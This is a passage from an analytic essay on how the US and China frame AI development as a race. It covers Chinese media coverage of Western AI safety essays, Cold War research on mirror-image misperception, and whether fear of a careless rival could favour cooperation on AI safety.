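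Calling AI development a race can also weaken advocates of caution in the other country. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who argue for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the mechanism is plausible, since anyone who asks for restraint at home has to explain why the rival won't exploit it.

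The best evidence against this effect comes from Chinese technology media. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays. All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years and emphasize competition between the United States and China.

| Essay | Argument | Chinese articles |
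|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | America should stay dominant through a state-led AI project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" | A story of a US-China race to superintelligence | More than 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

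About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays' claims. Many were urgent and sympathetic in tone. The technology account AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he supports chip controls and treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat in his essay.

Chinese readers often didn't see the passages about US-China competition. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, from 60 per cent for "AI 2027" to 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. One firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". A financial news site published almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the CCP. Editors were probably censoring themselves, according to the study, since the originals were freely available and some sources discussed China openly. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

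The study suggests that Chinese readers will take a Western warning about AI seriously once the accusation against China is removed. It doesn't prove this, because nobody compared how the same readers reacted to versions with and without the accusation. A neutral article also doesn't necessarily mean that its writer was convinced. And state-affiliated outlets, which led the attack on Amodei in September, made up very little of the sample.

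One drawback of the cuts is that a reader who knew Amodei only from these summaries would have learned a lot about loss of control but very little about why he wants to keep chips from China. That reader would have been surprised by his September essay.

### Character and circumstances

Psychologists noticed during the Cold War that rivals explain the same behaviour differently depending on which side does it. Bronfenbrenner (1963), in *Young Trees*, recalled showing American schoolchildren his photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. Asked why the trees were there, one child said they stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, and another said that planting them made work for prisoners. The children explained that American roads had trees too, for shade and to keep the dust down.

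Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian speaker who had visited the Soviet Union, found that Soviet citizens' distorted picture of America closely resembled the American picture of them. He called this a "mirror image" and warned that it could become self-fulfilling. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) sees the same pattern today, with Washington and Beijing each describing the other as expansionist and exploitative.

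Open-weight models are a good modern equivalent of the trees. Both governments want the world to adopt their own country's models, but the House chairmen treat the spread of Chinese models as a plan to make other countries dependent.

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposed several habits of governments that fit the seven cases:

- They see other states as more hostile than they are.
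- They see others as more united and coordinated than they are. The House chairmen did this with China's varied AI companies, and some Chinese experts did it with both sides of the American debate about slowing down.
- They blame unwelcome behaviour on the other side's motives and overlook their own part in provoking it. The Pentagon's reported plan to probe Chinese networks is an example, since an American source and Beijing each blamed it on the other country.
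- They assume that intentions they don't hide are obvious to others. Amodei may have made this mistake with his chip controls, which Global Times took for containment.

Jervis qualified this argument by warning against treating states as if they were individuals and noting that evidence about another country's intentions usually supports several readings. Suspicion can also be logical, since Chinese law does require models to follow the party's line and American officials do say they want dominance. A government may even prefer to overestimate hostility because underestimating it could do more harm.

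Later research partly addresses the worry that findings about individuals may not apply to states. In three large experiments, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices. But the tendency to explain others' behaviour by their character is weaker in East Asia. Abbe reports that American observers fall back on character when motives are unclear, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes.

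This matches the two charges to some extent. The American charge is often about China's political system, and the Chinese charge is often about the pressure of profit and competition. But when China accuses America of "hegemony", it is judging America's character. Chinese state media also write for effect, so their articles are poor evidence of how anyone in Beijing sees America.

Asking each side to imagine the other's point of view can backfire. In a survey experiment in China and the United States, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) found that taking the other side's perspective changed the policies people preferred, often towards escalation. Someone who imagines how threatened the rival feels may conclude that the rival is about to act. Abbe therefore recommends looking for information that tests one's assumptions, which is more demanding than empathy and probably more useful.

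### A careless rival as a reason to talk

Fear of a careless rival can also lead to cooperation, because an accident in one country could harm the other. In the example, a side that puts its own risk at 2 per cent and its rival's at 20 expects to cut the total risk from 11 to 7.4 per cent by racing to raise its chance of being first to 70 per cent. With even odds of being first, it would get the same result by helping the rival reduce its risk from 20 to 12.8 per cent. Helping does not require rushing, and it works even if the side has misjudged who is careless, as long as the exchange makes at least one side safer.

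The leaders' meetings are the best evidence for this effect, since Bessent negotiated an incident channel with a country whose models he called dangerous. Amodei also distrusted Beijing while calling for coordination. Many people may find such views compatible. In GovAI's experiment, support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China, with a correlation of -0.05.

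The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by cooperating on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations while they were still rivals, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) points out.

Other cases, such as the House inquiries and Global Times' reply to Amodei, suggest the opposite. Public opinion puts little pressure on the two governments to support international regulation. The survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

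Whether blame leads to talks probably depends on what the accuser fears. An accuser who fears a rival's accident has a reason to help prevent it, for example by sharing a shutdown test, but one who fears the rival's success has no such reason. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with an enmity of 1 gains nothing when its rival becomes safer, because it considers the rival's working AI as bad as a disaster. Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead and Beijing's complaints about hegemony both express fear of the rival's success, which a better shutdown test would not reduce.
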